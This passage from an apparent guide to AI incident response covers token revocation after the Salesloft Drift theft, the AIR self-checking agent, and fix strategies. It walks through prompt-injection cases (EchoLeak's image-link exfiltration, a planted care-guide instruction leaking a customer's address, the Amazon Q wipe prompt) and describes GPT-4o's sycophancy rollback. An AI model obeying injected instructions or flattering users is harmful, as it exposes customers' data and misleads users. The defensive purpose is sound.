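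| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | Revoked the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | Notified Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare | Disabled its Drift account, revoked the secrets and removed all Salesloft software |
| 28 August | Google | Revoked the tokens that connected Drift Email to Google Workspace and disabled the connection |
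| 28 August | Salesforce | Disabled its connections to Salesloft's other products |
| 5 September | Salesloft | Took Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesloft and Salesforce | Restored the connection for Salesloft's other products |
| 16 September | Salesloft | Brought Drift back, with some integrations still to follow |

None of these measures involved Drift's model. The first revocation disabled the Salesforce tokens, but it came three days after the intruder stole the text of Cloudflare's support tickets on 17 August. The intruder copied the text in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed what happened from the remaining logs.

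That revocation was also too narrow. Salesloft told customers on 20 August that the problem didn't affect anyone who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. Eight days later, Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read a very small number of email accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised. The software company Elastic received no notification but investigated anyway and found one exposed email account.

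The first notice may have made things worse by asking administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. As Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out, it didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated for Salesloft, later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. Customers who reconnected promptly therefore gave new tokens to a system that the intruder might still have been able to enter. Salesloft said at the time that it saw no continuing malicious activity, but it would have been safer to leave Drift disconnected until somebody had checked its servers.

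Customers still had work to do after the revocations. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens it managed, but some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which work much like passwords for software, and had to cancel those keys themselves in each service. Larsen and colleagues also told customers to check their logs and search the stolen data for secrets, because revoking Drift's token does not disable a password that someone pasted into a support ticket. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen tickets and replaced them all, although it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. It also disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce system and reconnected them one by one with new secrets.

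A few companies had limited the damage in advance. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes how the intruder tried a stolen token on the identity company's Salesforce system and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Sophos (2025) had never connected Drift directly to Salesforce. The security company Zscaler was exposed even though it had stopped using Drift in July. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that the token was still active because Zscaler planned to retire it at the end of August. An organisation that stops using an AI product should revoke the product's tokens the same day, or at least restrict them to known addresses during the changeover.

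The method has worked again since. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes thefts from late October 2025 that used tokens taken from another software company, Gainsight. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that a June 2026 breach at the market research platform Klue exposed its customers' Salesforce data.

### AIR, an agent that contains its own incidents

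The response to the theft from Cloudflare took days, although the theft itself took minutes. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tried to close this kind of gap for an agent's own mistakes by building incident response into the agent's loop.

AIR works from short rules in ordinary language. Each rule names a tool, describes an incident and says what to do about it. One rule, for example, applies whenever the agent runs Python code. The incident is a sensitive file copied into an unprotected folder, and the remedy is to delete the copy and check for others. The process has four steps:

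1. After the agent uses a tool, AIR finds the rules for that tool. The agent inspects its surroundings and recent actions and judges whether the incident has happened.
2. If it has, the agent carries out the remedy with its own tools and abandons the original task.
3. The agent writes a new guardrail rule that describes the kind of plan that led to the incident.
4. From then on, the agent checks each new plan against that rule, and AIR blocks any plan that matches.

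The researchers tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5. Many of the risky tasks caused no incident because the agent refused or failed, so the researchers measured detection only on tasks that caused an incident.

| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Average time on harmless tasks, without and with AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 750 | 567 | 542 | Not reported |
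| Does simulated household tasks | 250 | 143 | 143 | 27 and 40 seconds |
| Uses a web browser | 210 | 47 | 44 | 65 and 91 seconds |

Xiao and colleagues report success rates above 90% for detecting incidents, repairing the damage and preventing a repeat. The repair rate covers only damage that can be undone, such as an extra copy of a file, which an agent can delete. It excludes irreversible damage, such as revealing an address to a stranger. The damage was irreversible in 18 of the 25 categories of coding task.

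When the researchers removed the written remedies and let the agent work out its own response, successful repairs fell from 92% to 81% in the household tests and from 98% to 77% in the browser tests. To test prevention, they ran the same sample of tasks three times. The coding agent's incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none, with only nine guardrail rules. Because the tasks were repeated, the results are better evidence that AIR prevents repeat incidents than that it prevents new kinds.

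AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks. By the rule of three, that is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%, or 350 needless interruptions in 10,000 conversations. The browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 harmless tasks, so the test gave AIR fewer chances to raise a false alarm than 85 completed tasks would have.

All of this depends on recognising the incident. People wrote the rules after reading the test sets' descriptions of the risks, whereas a retailer has to guess what will go wrong. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, detection fell to 85% for the coding agent and 89% for the browser agent. Rules also run only after the agent uses a tool. A false promise about returns would not trigger a rule unless the retailer set up sending a reply as a tool, and even then the agent would need to know the correct policy.

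The bigger weakness is that the agent judges itself. If a poisoned document has led the agent to look up the wrong customer, another sentence in the document might lead it to treat the lookup as authorised. The browser tests included phishing pages, but Xiao and colleagues report no test in which an attacker tried to fool the check. They accept that AIR depends on the agent's reasoning, and suggest passing uncertain cases to a person or a second checker. For the Alder leak, the simple rule comparing customer numbers would be faster and much harder to fool. AIR is more promising for harms that no such comparison can detect.

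### The dispute over automatic shutdown

People who favour automatic shutdown can point out that Cloudflare lost its data in three minutes. In the Alder case, the SOC analyst needed 17 minutes after the alert just to confirm the leak. Okta wants software companies to adopt a common standard that would let applications share warnings and revoke a stolen token everywhere at once. Okta has an interest in the idea because it sells identity software and helped to start the standard, but the problem it wants to solve has occurred. In August 2025, the tokens for Drift Email stayed valid for eight days after Salesloft had revoked the ones for Salesforce.

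However, a broad shutdown can do a lot of damage when nothing is wrong. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) records that Salesforce cut off all of Salesloft's products on 28 August, although investigators had found no malicious activity in any product except Drift. During the ten days the connection was down, sales staff had to import contacts from files and their work didn't reach Salesforce. Customers then had to reconcile the two sets of data. Salesforce's caution was reasonable, since nobody had yet verified that Drift was separate from the other products. But people made that decision once, after an actual theft, and software that did the same after every alert would cause intolerable disruption.

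The customer-number rule described earlier raised 30 alerts a day, 20 of them false. If each alert switched the agent off for 20 minutes while someone checked, customers could lose it for ten hours a day, including six hours and 40 minutes because of false alerts. Ending only the affected conversation and passing it to staff would instead make 20 customers a day wait needlessly.

An attacker can also trigger a shutdown on purpose. Suppose the retailer's agent switches itself off after ten suspected injections in an hour. Anyone who learns this can keep it offline through the week before Christmas by sending ten suspicious emails an hour. Automatically suspending senders has a similar flaw, because an attacker can forge a customer's email address and get the customer blocked. With a system like AIR, an attacker might provoke incidents until the agent writes rules that block legitimate work,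 so a person should review new rules before they become permanent.

The best compromise is to limit each automatic action to what the suspicious person or document can affect. Software can safely end a conversation, hold a refund or quarantine a newly changed page, because staff can reverse all of these within minutes. It could also revoke the database token when somebody uses it without a matching trace, since an outsider can produce that signal only with the token or some other way into the database. Someone given the authority in advance should normally decide whether to shut down the whole agent. Software should do so itself only when the harm is both fast and irreversible, such as a run of large payments, because even a false alarm then does less damage than waiting.

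### Criteria for turning the system back on

CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, starting with the most important capabilities, with closer monitoring and leaders' approval at key stages. It calls for verification criteria but leaves organisations to choose them. The retailer could require all of the following:

- Staff know how the attacker or fault got in, or have closed every route they consider plausible.
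- They have checked the documents, index, memory, tool descriptions and prompt, and replaced every secret the attacker could have read.
- They have saved the evidence.
- The input that caused the incident no longer causes harm in repeated tests.
- An alert would catch a recurrence, and someone is on duty to act on it.
- The off switch works, and somebody other than the engineer who made the fix has approved the restart.

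Salesloft's request on 20 August that customers reconnect Drift would have failed the first two. It restarted Drift more carefully in September, after replacing credentials, improving its logs and reducing privileges, and it brought back chat and reporting before all the integrations were ready.

The retailer can restart its agent in a similar order after the Alder leak:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What must be true first |
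|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer questions from help pages, with no access to customer data | Staff have checked every page and removed the suppliers' guides |
| 2 | Look up orders | The database refuses requests for anyone but the signed-in customer |
| 3 | Use suppliers' guides and notes from earlier chats | Someone checks each changed guide, and staff have cleared any planted notes |
| 4 | Pay refunds up to $40 | The earlier stages have run without a related alert for a week |

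Sometimes the first criterion cannot be fully met. If the supplier never learns how the attacker got into its account, the retailer can stay at stage 2 for months, without the care guides, the agent's memory or automatic refunds. Staff can pay refunds by hand. Staying at stage 2 is better than keeping the whole service closed, or declaring the cause found because people are tired of waiting.

Before the restart, staff should also mark as finished any emails in the queue that they answered by hand while the agent was off. There may be 600 of them, and the agent could otherwise answer them all again. At stage 4, it could also pay the same refunds twice.

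## Choosing a fix for the model, the prompt or the integration

After the Alder leak, the retailer's agent should look up orders again only once the database rejects requests for any orders except the signed-in customer's. The staff could also reword the system prompt, block certain phrases or move to another model. Somebody will probably suggest changing the prompt first, because it takes five minutes.

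### Eight kinds of fix

| Fix | Who can make it | Usual time | Does it remove the fault? | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | The retailer, or the seller of a finished product | Minutes to hours | Only if the prompt contained the mistake; otherwise the fault becomes rarer | Answers on other subjects; the agent may refuse ordinary requests |
| Add a guardrail rule | The retailer; the provider for built-in filters | Hours | Yes, if the rule compares exact values; a rule about wording makes the fault rarer | Innocent messages that match the rule |
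| Retrain a classifier | Its owner, often the provider or a security company | Days to weeks | No, only rarer | Detection of older attacks; false alarms may increase |
| Clean the data | The retailer, or the supplier of the document | Hours for one page, weeks for a whole store | Yes for that text, until someone adds more | Answers that relied on the deleted pages |
| Narrow permissions | The retailer | Hours to weeks | It blocks the forbidden action, but the model is as easy to fool as before | Legitimate tasks and other programs that use the same access |
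| Patch software | The vendor writes the patch; users install it unless the vendor runs the software | Days to months to write, minutes to install | Yes, if the patch covers every route | Integrations that relied on the old behaviour |
| Change the model version | The retailer, among the versions on offer | Minutes to switch, days to test | Sometimes, if the fault came with the version | Prompts written for the old version |
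| Retrain the model | The provider | Weeks to months | No, only rarer | Abilities unrelated to the fault |

The times are rough estimates for a company like the retailer, and they leave out most testing and approval.

The right fix depends on the cause. Reid should correct the old help page, since his replays showed that removing it stopped the 90-day promises. He could also add a guardrail that compares any number of days in an answer about returns with the 30 in the policy. This check would catch "90 days" every time but miss "three months", and it would hold back a correct answer that mentions a 60-day guarantee on the soles.

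After revoking the stolen database token, the retailer should issue one that works only from the agent's own server.

CoSAI's summary of ways to remove the cause of an incident lists retraining or patching models, cleaning data and replacing keys. It treats tighter permissions mainly as a way to contain one, but for an agent they are often the best permanent fix.

### A sterner prompt or a narrower token

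In the Alder leak, a line planted in a care guide let customer 31552 obtain customer 20417's address. Reid could add a sentence to the system prompt forbidding the agent from revealing one customer's details to another, whatever instructions a document contains.

Suppose the planted line works in 60 of 100 replays with the old prompt and in 3 of 100 with the new one. An attacker who keeps opening new chats would still succeed after about 33 attempts on average, or roughly half an hour at a minute each. The 3% applies only to the line that Reid tested, and the attacker can write another. The new prompt may also make the agent refuse to confirm customers' own delivery addresses.

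The alternative is to replace "support-agent-07", which opens every customer's record, with a token that opens only one:

1. When someone signs in as customer 31552, the shop's login system creates a token that carries that number and expires after an hour.
2. The agent's software attaches this token to every database query in the conversation. The model never sees the token and can't change it.
3. The model reads the care guide and requests the record of customer 20417, just as before.
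4. The database compares the two numbers and refuses.
5. The model receives an error message, so it has no address to reveal.

The attacker can't affect step 4 by rewording the care guide, because the database doesn't use the guide. But the customer number must come from the login system. If Reid only tells the model to fill in the current customer's number, the model may follow the planted line and fill in a different one.

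This fix has drawbacks too. Couples who share an account will need help from staff more often. Anyone can forge the sender's address on an email, so the agent can't safely look up orders for people who email and will have to send them a link to sign in. The work may take a day if the database can already check individual customers, or several weeks if every program uses one account with full access.

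The narrower token also leaves the altered care guide in place. If customer 20417 asks about waterproofing, the database will correctly return her own record, and a planted instruction in the guide could make the agent send her address to an outside website by hiding it in a link. Reid still has to remove the guide, and he should stop the agent's replies from loading anything from outside websites. The narrower token is the most important fix because it protects every customer who isn't in the conversation.

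### Microsoft's three stages

The retailer can't leave customers exposed for as long as it takes to build the new token. Microsoft deals with this by fixing AI incidents in three stages.

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* describes three stages of response. Within an hour, responders stop active harm by blocking inputs known to be bad, applying filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related cases and widen the mitigations to cover them. There may be thousands of cases, so Microsoft considers automation essential. In the third stage, which is allowed "days/weeks", responders fix the problem at its source by updating classifiers, adjusting models and making wider changes to the system.

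At the retailer, the analyst completed the first stage by switching the agent off 28 minutes after the leak. By Wednesday afternoon, staff should have searched every supplier's guide, help page and stored note for similar instructions, and checked the old traces for other lookups of the wrong customer. The new token and a check on incoming guides belong to the third stage.

The third stage may never happen. Once the agent has stopped leaking addresses, Reid's manager may want him back on the Christmas sale. Microsoft recommends giving each stage an owner, written criteria for starting and finishing it, and a watch period afterwards. It concedes that teams with immature incident processes may not keep this up. A small retailer, where the same two people do everything, should at least set a date for the permanent fix before anyone goes home.

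Microsoft calls lists of allowed and blocked inputs necessary in an emergency but "a losing proposition as a permanent solution", because attackers adapt. If the retailer blocks the words "look up customer 20417", the attacker can spell out the number or write in Portuguese. Such blocks are especially tempting to leave in place because they seem to work.

Microsoft recommends classifiers and systemic fixes as the lasting solution. Classifiers generalise better than a list of phrases and are well suited to harmful content, which Microsoft's advice also covers. They are much less reliable against an attacker who can keep rewording an instruction, as Microsoft found with its own product.

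### EchoLeak and a repair by the vendor

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security told Microsoft that a stranger could steal this information by sending the employee one email, even if the employee didn't click on anything. When Copilot later retrieved the email to answer a question, instructions hidden in the email made Copilot put confidential data into the web address of an image. The employee's software then tried to load the image, which sent the data to the attacker.

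According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the whole chat history and any files it had fetched. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past several safeguards. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email because it read like an ordinary business request. A filter that removed outside links didn't recognise every format, and a restriction on image sources had a gap.

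| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft |
| April | Microsoft attempted a first fix |
| May | Microsoft found further problems and then deployed a full fix on its servers |
| 11 June | Aim published its research, and the flaw appeared in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711 |

Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, told Goldman (2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*) that five months was very long for such a repair. The fix itself took about four months, and publication followed in the fifth. Gruss said it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain an unfamiliar kind of flaw to them. The failed attempt in April also shows why a patch can be incomplete when an attack has several routes.

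Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers and required no action from them. The repair reached all customers at once. But they had used a vulnerable product for months without knowing it, and had no patch they could install themselves.

The repair closed routes by which data could leave, but didn't make the model immune to instructions in emails. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that remove certain links and images from incoming messages. They also report that Microsoft added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. The drawback of those options is that an assistant that ignores outside email can't summarise a customer's complaint.

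Other Copilot flaws that could disclose information followed in 2026. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and *CVE-2026-42824* both state that the company has fixed the problem and users do not need to take any action.

### The Amazon Q extension and a repair by users

Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is available as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* reports that the extension had nearly a million installations when an attacker added malicious code to it on 13 July 2025. The code contained a prompt that asked an AI agent to wipe the developer's machine and cloud resources, according to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025).

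The attacker got in through an access token with permissions that were too broad. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token was in the extension's build settings and let the attacker change the public source code. The build system then automatically included the change in version 1.84.0. A read-only token would have prevented this, whatever the planted prompt said.

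AWS replaced the credentials, removed the malicious code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. It published a bulletin on 23 July, ten days after the attacker's change. The code had reached users, but a syntax error stopped it from running, which may have saved some of them from losing their files.

Unlike the EchoLeak repair, this one required users to act. Withdrawing 1.84.0 prevented new installations but left existing copies on developers' computers. AWS told customers to replace that version, and any copies other people had adapted from it, with an updated one. If the retailer's developers use the extension, someone has to find every laptop that has it, including any where a contractor installed it without approval.

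Later flaws in the same family of products raised similar problems. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes prompt injection issues in its coding tools, where a malicious file could trigger commands without a person's confirmation. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) concerns a fault in versions before 1.65.0 of the program underlying the extensions. An employee who checks only the extension's version number could therefore miss it.

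For each AI product, the retailer's inventory should record whether repairs arrive automatically or someone has to install them and, if someone does, that person's name.

### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made the strongest argument that prompt injection can never be fully fixed. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares the problem with SQL injection, an older problem that it resembles.

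SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into a search box, and a badly written website passes it to the database as part of a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text. SQL injection caused many thefts around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

A language model has no equivalent separation. Developers can mark which part of the input is data, or train the model to give instructions priority, but the model still processes both in the same way. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He advises organisations to assume that an attacker can fool the model, to limit the harm with safeguards that don't depend on the model, and to avoid using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. He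 also warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection completely.

This argument concerns how current models work and doesn't rule out a future design that keeps instructions and data apart. Gruss told Goldman that researchers were working on models that distinguish the two better, but a retailer that has to fix its agent this week can't use such a design.

OpenAI has the same goal but puts more effort into the model. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company protects an agent that operates a web browser for its user. OpenAI trained a second AI system to attack the agent. The attacker writes an injection, tries it in a simulation, studies the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the text before trying again. When it finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and releases the new version to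 all users. The company also uses the results to improve its monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI found this attack before it knew of anyone using it. Its account gives no before-and-after success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much safer each round made the agent. OpenAI says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compares it to scams against people. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need.

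A deployer benefits from this kind of hardening whenever it moves to a better model, but shouldn't give the agent more access because of it.

### Designs that assume the model can be fooled

David C recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. He credits this rule to a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who emails the retailer has no right to open customer records, so an agent that has just read the stranger's email shouldn't have that right either.

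The rule is stricter than the narrower token. A boot supplier has no right to see customers' orders, so after reading the supplier's care guide the agent couldn't look up any orders, even the signed-in customer's own. This would have prevented the earlier leak through a hidden web link, but it would also stop the agent from answering, in one conversation, a sensible question such as "How do I waterproof the boots I bought last week?"

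The retailer could avoid this by using two models, one that reads the care guides without access to any tools and another that looks up the order without seeing the guides. Ordinary software would then combine the two results. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of research on agents, finds that separating untrusted text in this way is effective but makes systems more complex and limits how well they combine information. Fixed restrictions on an agent's actions give strong guarantees but make the agent less flexible.

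*Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote with agencies from Australia, New Zealand, the UK and the US, goes further and recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. On a strict reading, the retailer's agent shouldn't look up home addresses at all. It could show the order number and delivery date, which are enough for most questions, and leave the address to the customer's account page.

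### What the results of 2026 add

Newer research mostly supports the pessimists about fixing the model, though it also suggests that hardening helps somewhat. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier automated attack methods found no successful injections against the strongest models. OpenAI's newer internal attack system, GPT-Red, reportedly does find them. Hardening has therefore made attacks more difficult for people with ordinary tools, which is useful even if a skilled attacker can still get through.

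Fixed tests, however, can make a defence look much better than it is. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapt to their target. PIGuard, a classifier protecting the small model GPT-4o mini, had blocked every attack in the fixed test, but 28% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. If a company tries to sell the retailer a filter with a perfect score, Reid should ask whether the testers could change their attacks after seeing the filter's responses.

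A public competition gives another reason for caution about scores. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes how the organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks covering 41 kinds of unwanted behaviour. For some combinations of model and behaviour, nobody had succeeded. Such results could help a deployer compare models, but a combination without a successful attack may still be vulnerable to attacks the contestants didn't find.

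More training doesn't always help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. A provider that has trained a model on a million attacks hasn't necessarily taught it to resist many kinds. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) concludes that prompt injection is "quite far from solved" despite near-perfect results on some benchmarks. It also reports that stronger models write more complex attacks, and recommends several layers of defence.

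Some of the defences that limited the whole system still protected against AutoDojo's adaptive attacks. That is encouraging for designs like the narrower token, but the evidence is thin. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that researchers had earlier attacked twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. It argues that confidence in defences that restrict an agent's actions is premature, because they have mostly not been tested against attackers who know how they work.

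The warning applies more to a second language model that judges each action than to a database that compares two customer numbers. Even so, someone who knows about the comparison will look for harmful actions it permits, such as a $40 refund on an order that arrived in perfect condition. The retailer can set its payment software to allow only one refund per order and to enforce a daily limit. If it can't afford the losses that remain, it should have staff handle refunds again.

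## Testing and releasing the fix

Reid now has a corrected help page, a reworded system prompt and a database that opens only the signed-in customer's record. Each change worked when he tried it separately. He still has to find out whether the changes work together and what else they have affected.

### The release, step by step

1. *Store everything as one release.* Reid saves the system prompt, guardrails and model version under a single number, along with the settings, tool descriptions and database permissions. Release 58 might combine prompt 32, guardrail set 12 and the provider's model of 14 August. If anyone changes one of these, the result is release 59 and needs its own tests.
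2. *Replay the incident.* He puts the altered Alder guide into a test copy of the system and asks about waterproofing. He runs the same test on release 57, which should still leak. If it doesn't, the test isn't reproducing the attack.
3. *Replay variants.* He rewrites the planted instruction in other words and languages, moves it to an email or a stored note, and has it ask for an order history instead of an address.
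4. *Run regression tests.* These check that ordinary tasks, such as finding a parcel or explaining the returns policy, still work.
5. *Release to a small share of customers.* Perhaps 10% get release 58. Reid assigns customers rather than messages, so nobody switches versions in the middle of a conversation.
6. *Compare the two groups.* He looks at errors, refusals, refunds and conversations passed to staff over the same days, because December's questions differ from November's.
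7. *Widen the release.* If nothing is wrong, he moves to 50% and then to everyone.
8. *Keep a tested rollback.* Someone practises returning to an earlier version before the release and times it.
9. *Hold a watch period.* Staff monitor the agent more closely for a set time after the last step.

A staged release normally gives the fix to some customers first and leaves the rest on the old version. After the Alder leak, that would keep 90% of customers exposed, so they should get the restricted agent, which answers questions from help pages and has no access to customer data.

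Rolling back to release 57 would reintroduce the leak, so Reid should prepare a rollback version that combines the old prompt with the new database limit, and test it as carefully as the fix.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose Reid asks release 58 about returns 300 times and never gets a wrong answer. As in his earlier replays, *n* independent runs all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the true error rate. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

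(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln 0.05 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 95% confidence, then, the error rate is below about 3/*n*, the same limit as for a classifier's false alarms. At 10,000 questions about returns a month, the remaining errors could be as follows:

| Clean runs | Error rate is below about | Wrong answers a month could still reach |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
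| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this calculation to safety tests and credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The exact figure for a 1% rate is 299 runs. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to support a claim about failures that happen once in 100 requests, but even a perfect score on it gives little evidence about failures that happen once in 10,000.

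If one of the 300 runs fails, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. If Reid adjusts the prompt until the same 300 questions all pass, the calculation no longer holds, because he has fitted the prompt to those questions. He needs new questions for the final count.

The test questions also have to resemble what customers ask. Running ten questions thirty times each gives 300 runs, but would miss an eleventh question that always fails. Repeated runs are still needed to judge any one question. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sent models the same prompts 100 times and found unsafe answers in about 5.5% of runs, even at temperature zero. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of the small model Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 runs for only 92.5% of prompts. That study recommends at least three runs per prompt.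 Reid should do far more than three for a past incident, but for ordinary tasks he should use most of his runs on different questions.

None of this applies to the database limit, which gives the same result every time. Reid can test it with a few dozen requests that cover every route to a record, such as a customer number, an email address, an order number or an expired token. These tests provide better evidence about the leak than 30,000 conversations with the model.

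### Attackers who adapt

The 3/*n* calculation assumes that future inputs come from the same mix as the tests. This is roughly true of customers' messages but not of attackers'. If one wording in 10,000 gets past the new prompt, Reid will probably miss it in 300 tries. An attacker who finds it can use it in every later message, so the failure rate for those messages may be close to 100%.

An attacker can also wait until the system passes its test before interfering, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite test can rule this out. Making the test stricter doesn't solve the problem. At the retailer, someone with access to the supplier's account could leave the care guides untouched during the test and edit one the following week. Reid therefore has to keep checking incoming guides after the release, and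 the SOC has to be able to withdraw the agent again.

The retailer learns more from testing when skilled attackers work on its side. Kaur gives an invented example of a testing campaign that would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails to break the system, that is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean results from a fixed test used to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. A day with a good tester may be more useful to the retailer than another week of replays, though nobody will know the tester's real success rates that precisely.

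### Fixes that block honest customers

A fix can pass every attack test by making the agent useless. Suppose Reid adds a guardrail that holds back replies with wording that looks like a leak. The agent has 40,000 conversations a month, 30 of them attacks. The guardrail stops 27 of the attacks, but also 3% of the legitimate conversations:

0.03 × 39,970 ≈ 1,199 customers.

That is about 44 honest customers for every attack stopped. If staff need six minutes for each, the guardrail adds 120 hours of work a month. Since the database already refuses requests for other people's records, Reid should probably remove the guardrail.

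A small regression test might not reveal that the guardrail blocks ordinary requests. With 20 ordinary requests, there is a 54% chance that it blocks none of them. With 100, there is a 95% chance that it blocks at least one. The requests should come from real conversations, with personal details removed, and include awkward ones, such as a customer asking the agent to ignore her last message.

Counting only correct answers can also hide this error. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint tests a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly for contact-centre staff. Verint counts "I don't know" separately from right and wrong answers, because it is better than a false answer but unhelpful if the documents contain the right one. The company also checks format and style. When a tool rewrote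 the prompt for a new model, errors fell on Verint's own test set, but the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2.1% to as much as 7.5%. The accuracy gain did not recur on a public test set.

### The small release and the watch period

A small release reveals common faults quickly but takes longer to reveal rare ones. With a 10% share, release 58 gets about 33 questions about returns a day. If the old 2% error rate remained, detecting it would take about 150 answers, which would take about five days to collect. A crash or a broken refund tool would show up within the first hour.

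Microsoft considers watch periods more important for AI than for ordinary patches, but doesn't say how long they should last. The retailer can work this out from its traffic. At 330 questions a day, staff need about five days to have a 95% chance of encountering a fault that affects one answer in 500, and about three months for one that affects one in 10,000.

These figures assume that a person or a program checks every answer. Software can search for return periods other than 30 days, so the retailer can monitor that fault for a long time with little effort. If people have to read the answers, the retailer will probably monitor for a week and accept that it may miss rare errors. Monitoring for attacks shouldn't end on a fixed date.

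### The GPT-4o rollback

A small release can also give misleading results when the fault makes users happier. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explained how the update had passed its review.

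The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's predefined tests generally gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI chose to release the update despite the testers' impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

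| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began the release |
| Friday 25 | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 | Began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The full rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Some users therefore had the faulty model for up to five days. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

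OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and A/B test results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, offer some updates to volunteers first and announce even subtle changes. The accounts date from the week of the rollback, so they can't show how well these measures worked.

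The retailer could easily make the same mistake. A customer who hears that she has 90 days to return her boots will probably give the agent a good rating. If Reid compares releases only by satisfaction, he may choose the one that invents generous policies. He needs at least one measure that gets worse when the agent does this, such as the share of replies that state the wrong return period. He should also formally consider a tester's unease when deciding, perhaps by requiring Marsh to answer it in writing before the release goes ahead.

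### Two changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X. In 2025 it had two serious incidents that began with changes to its instructions rather than to its model.

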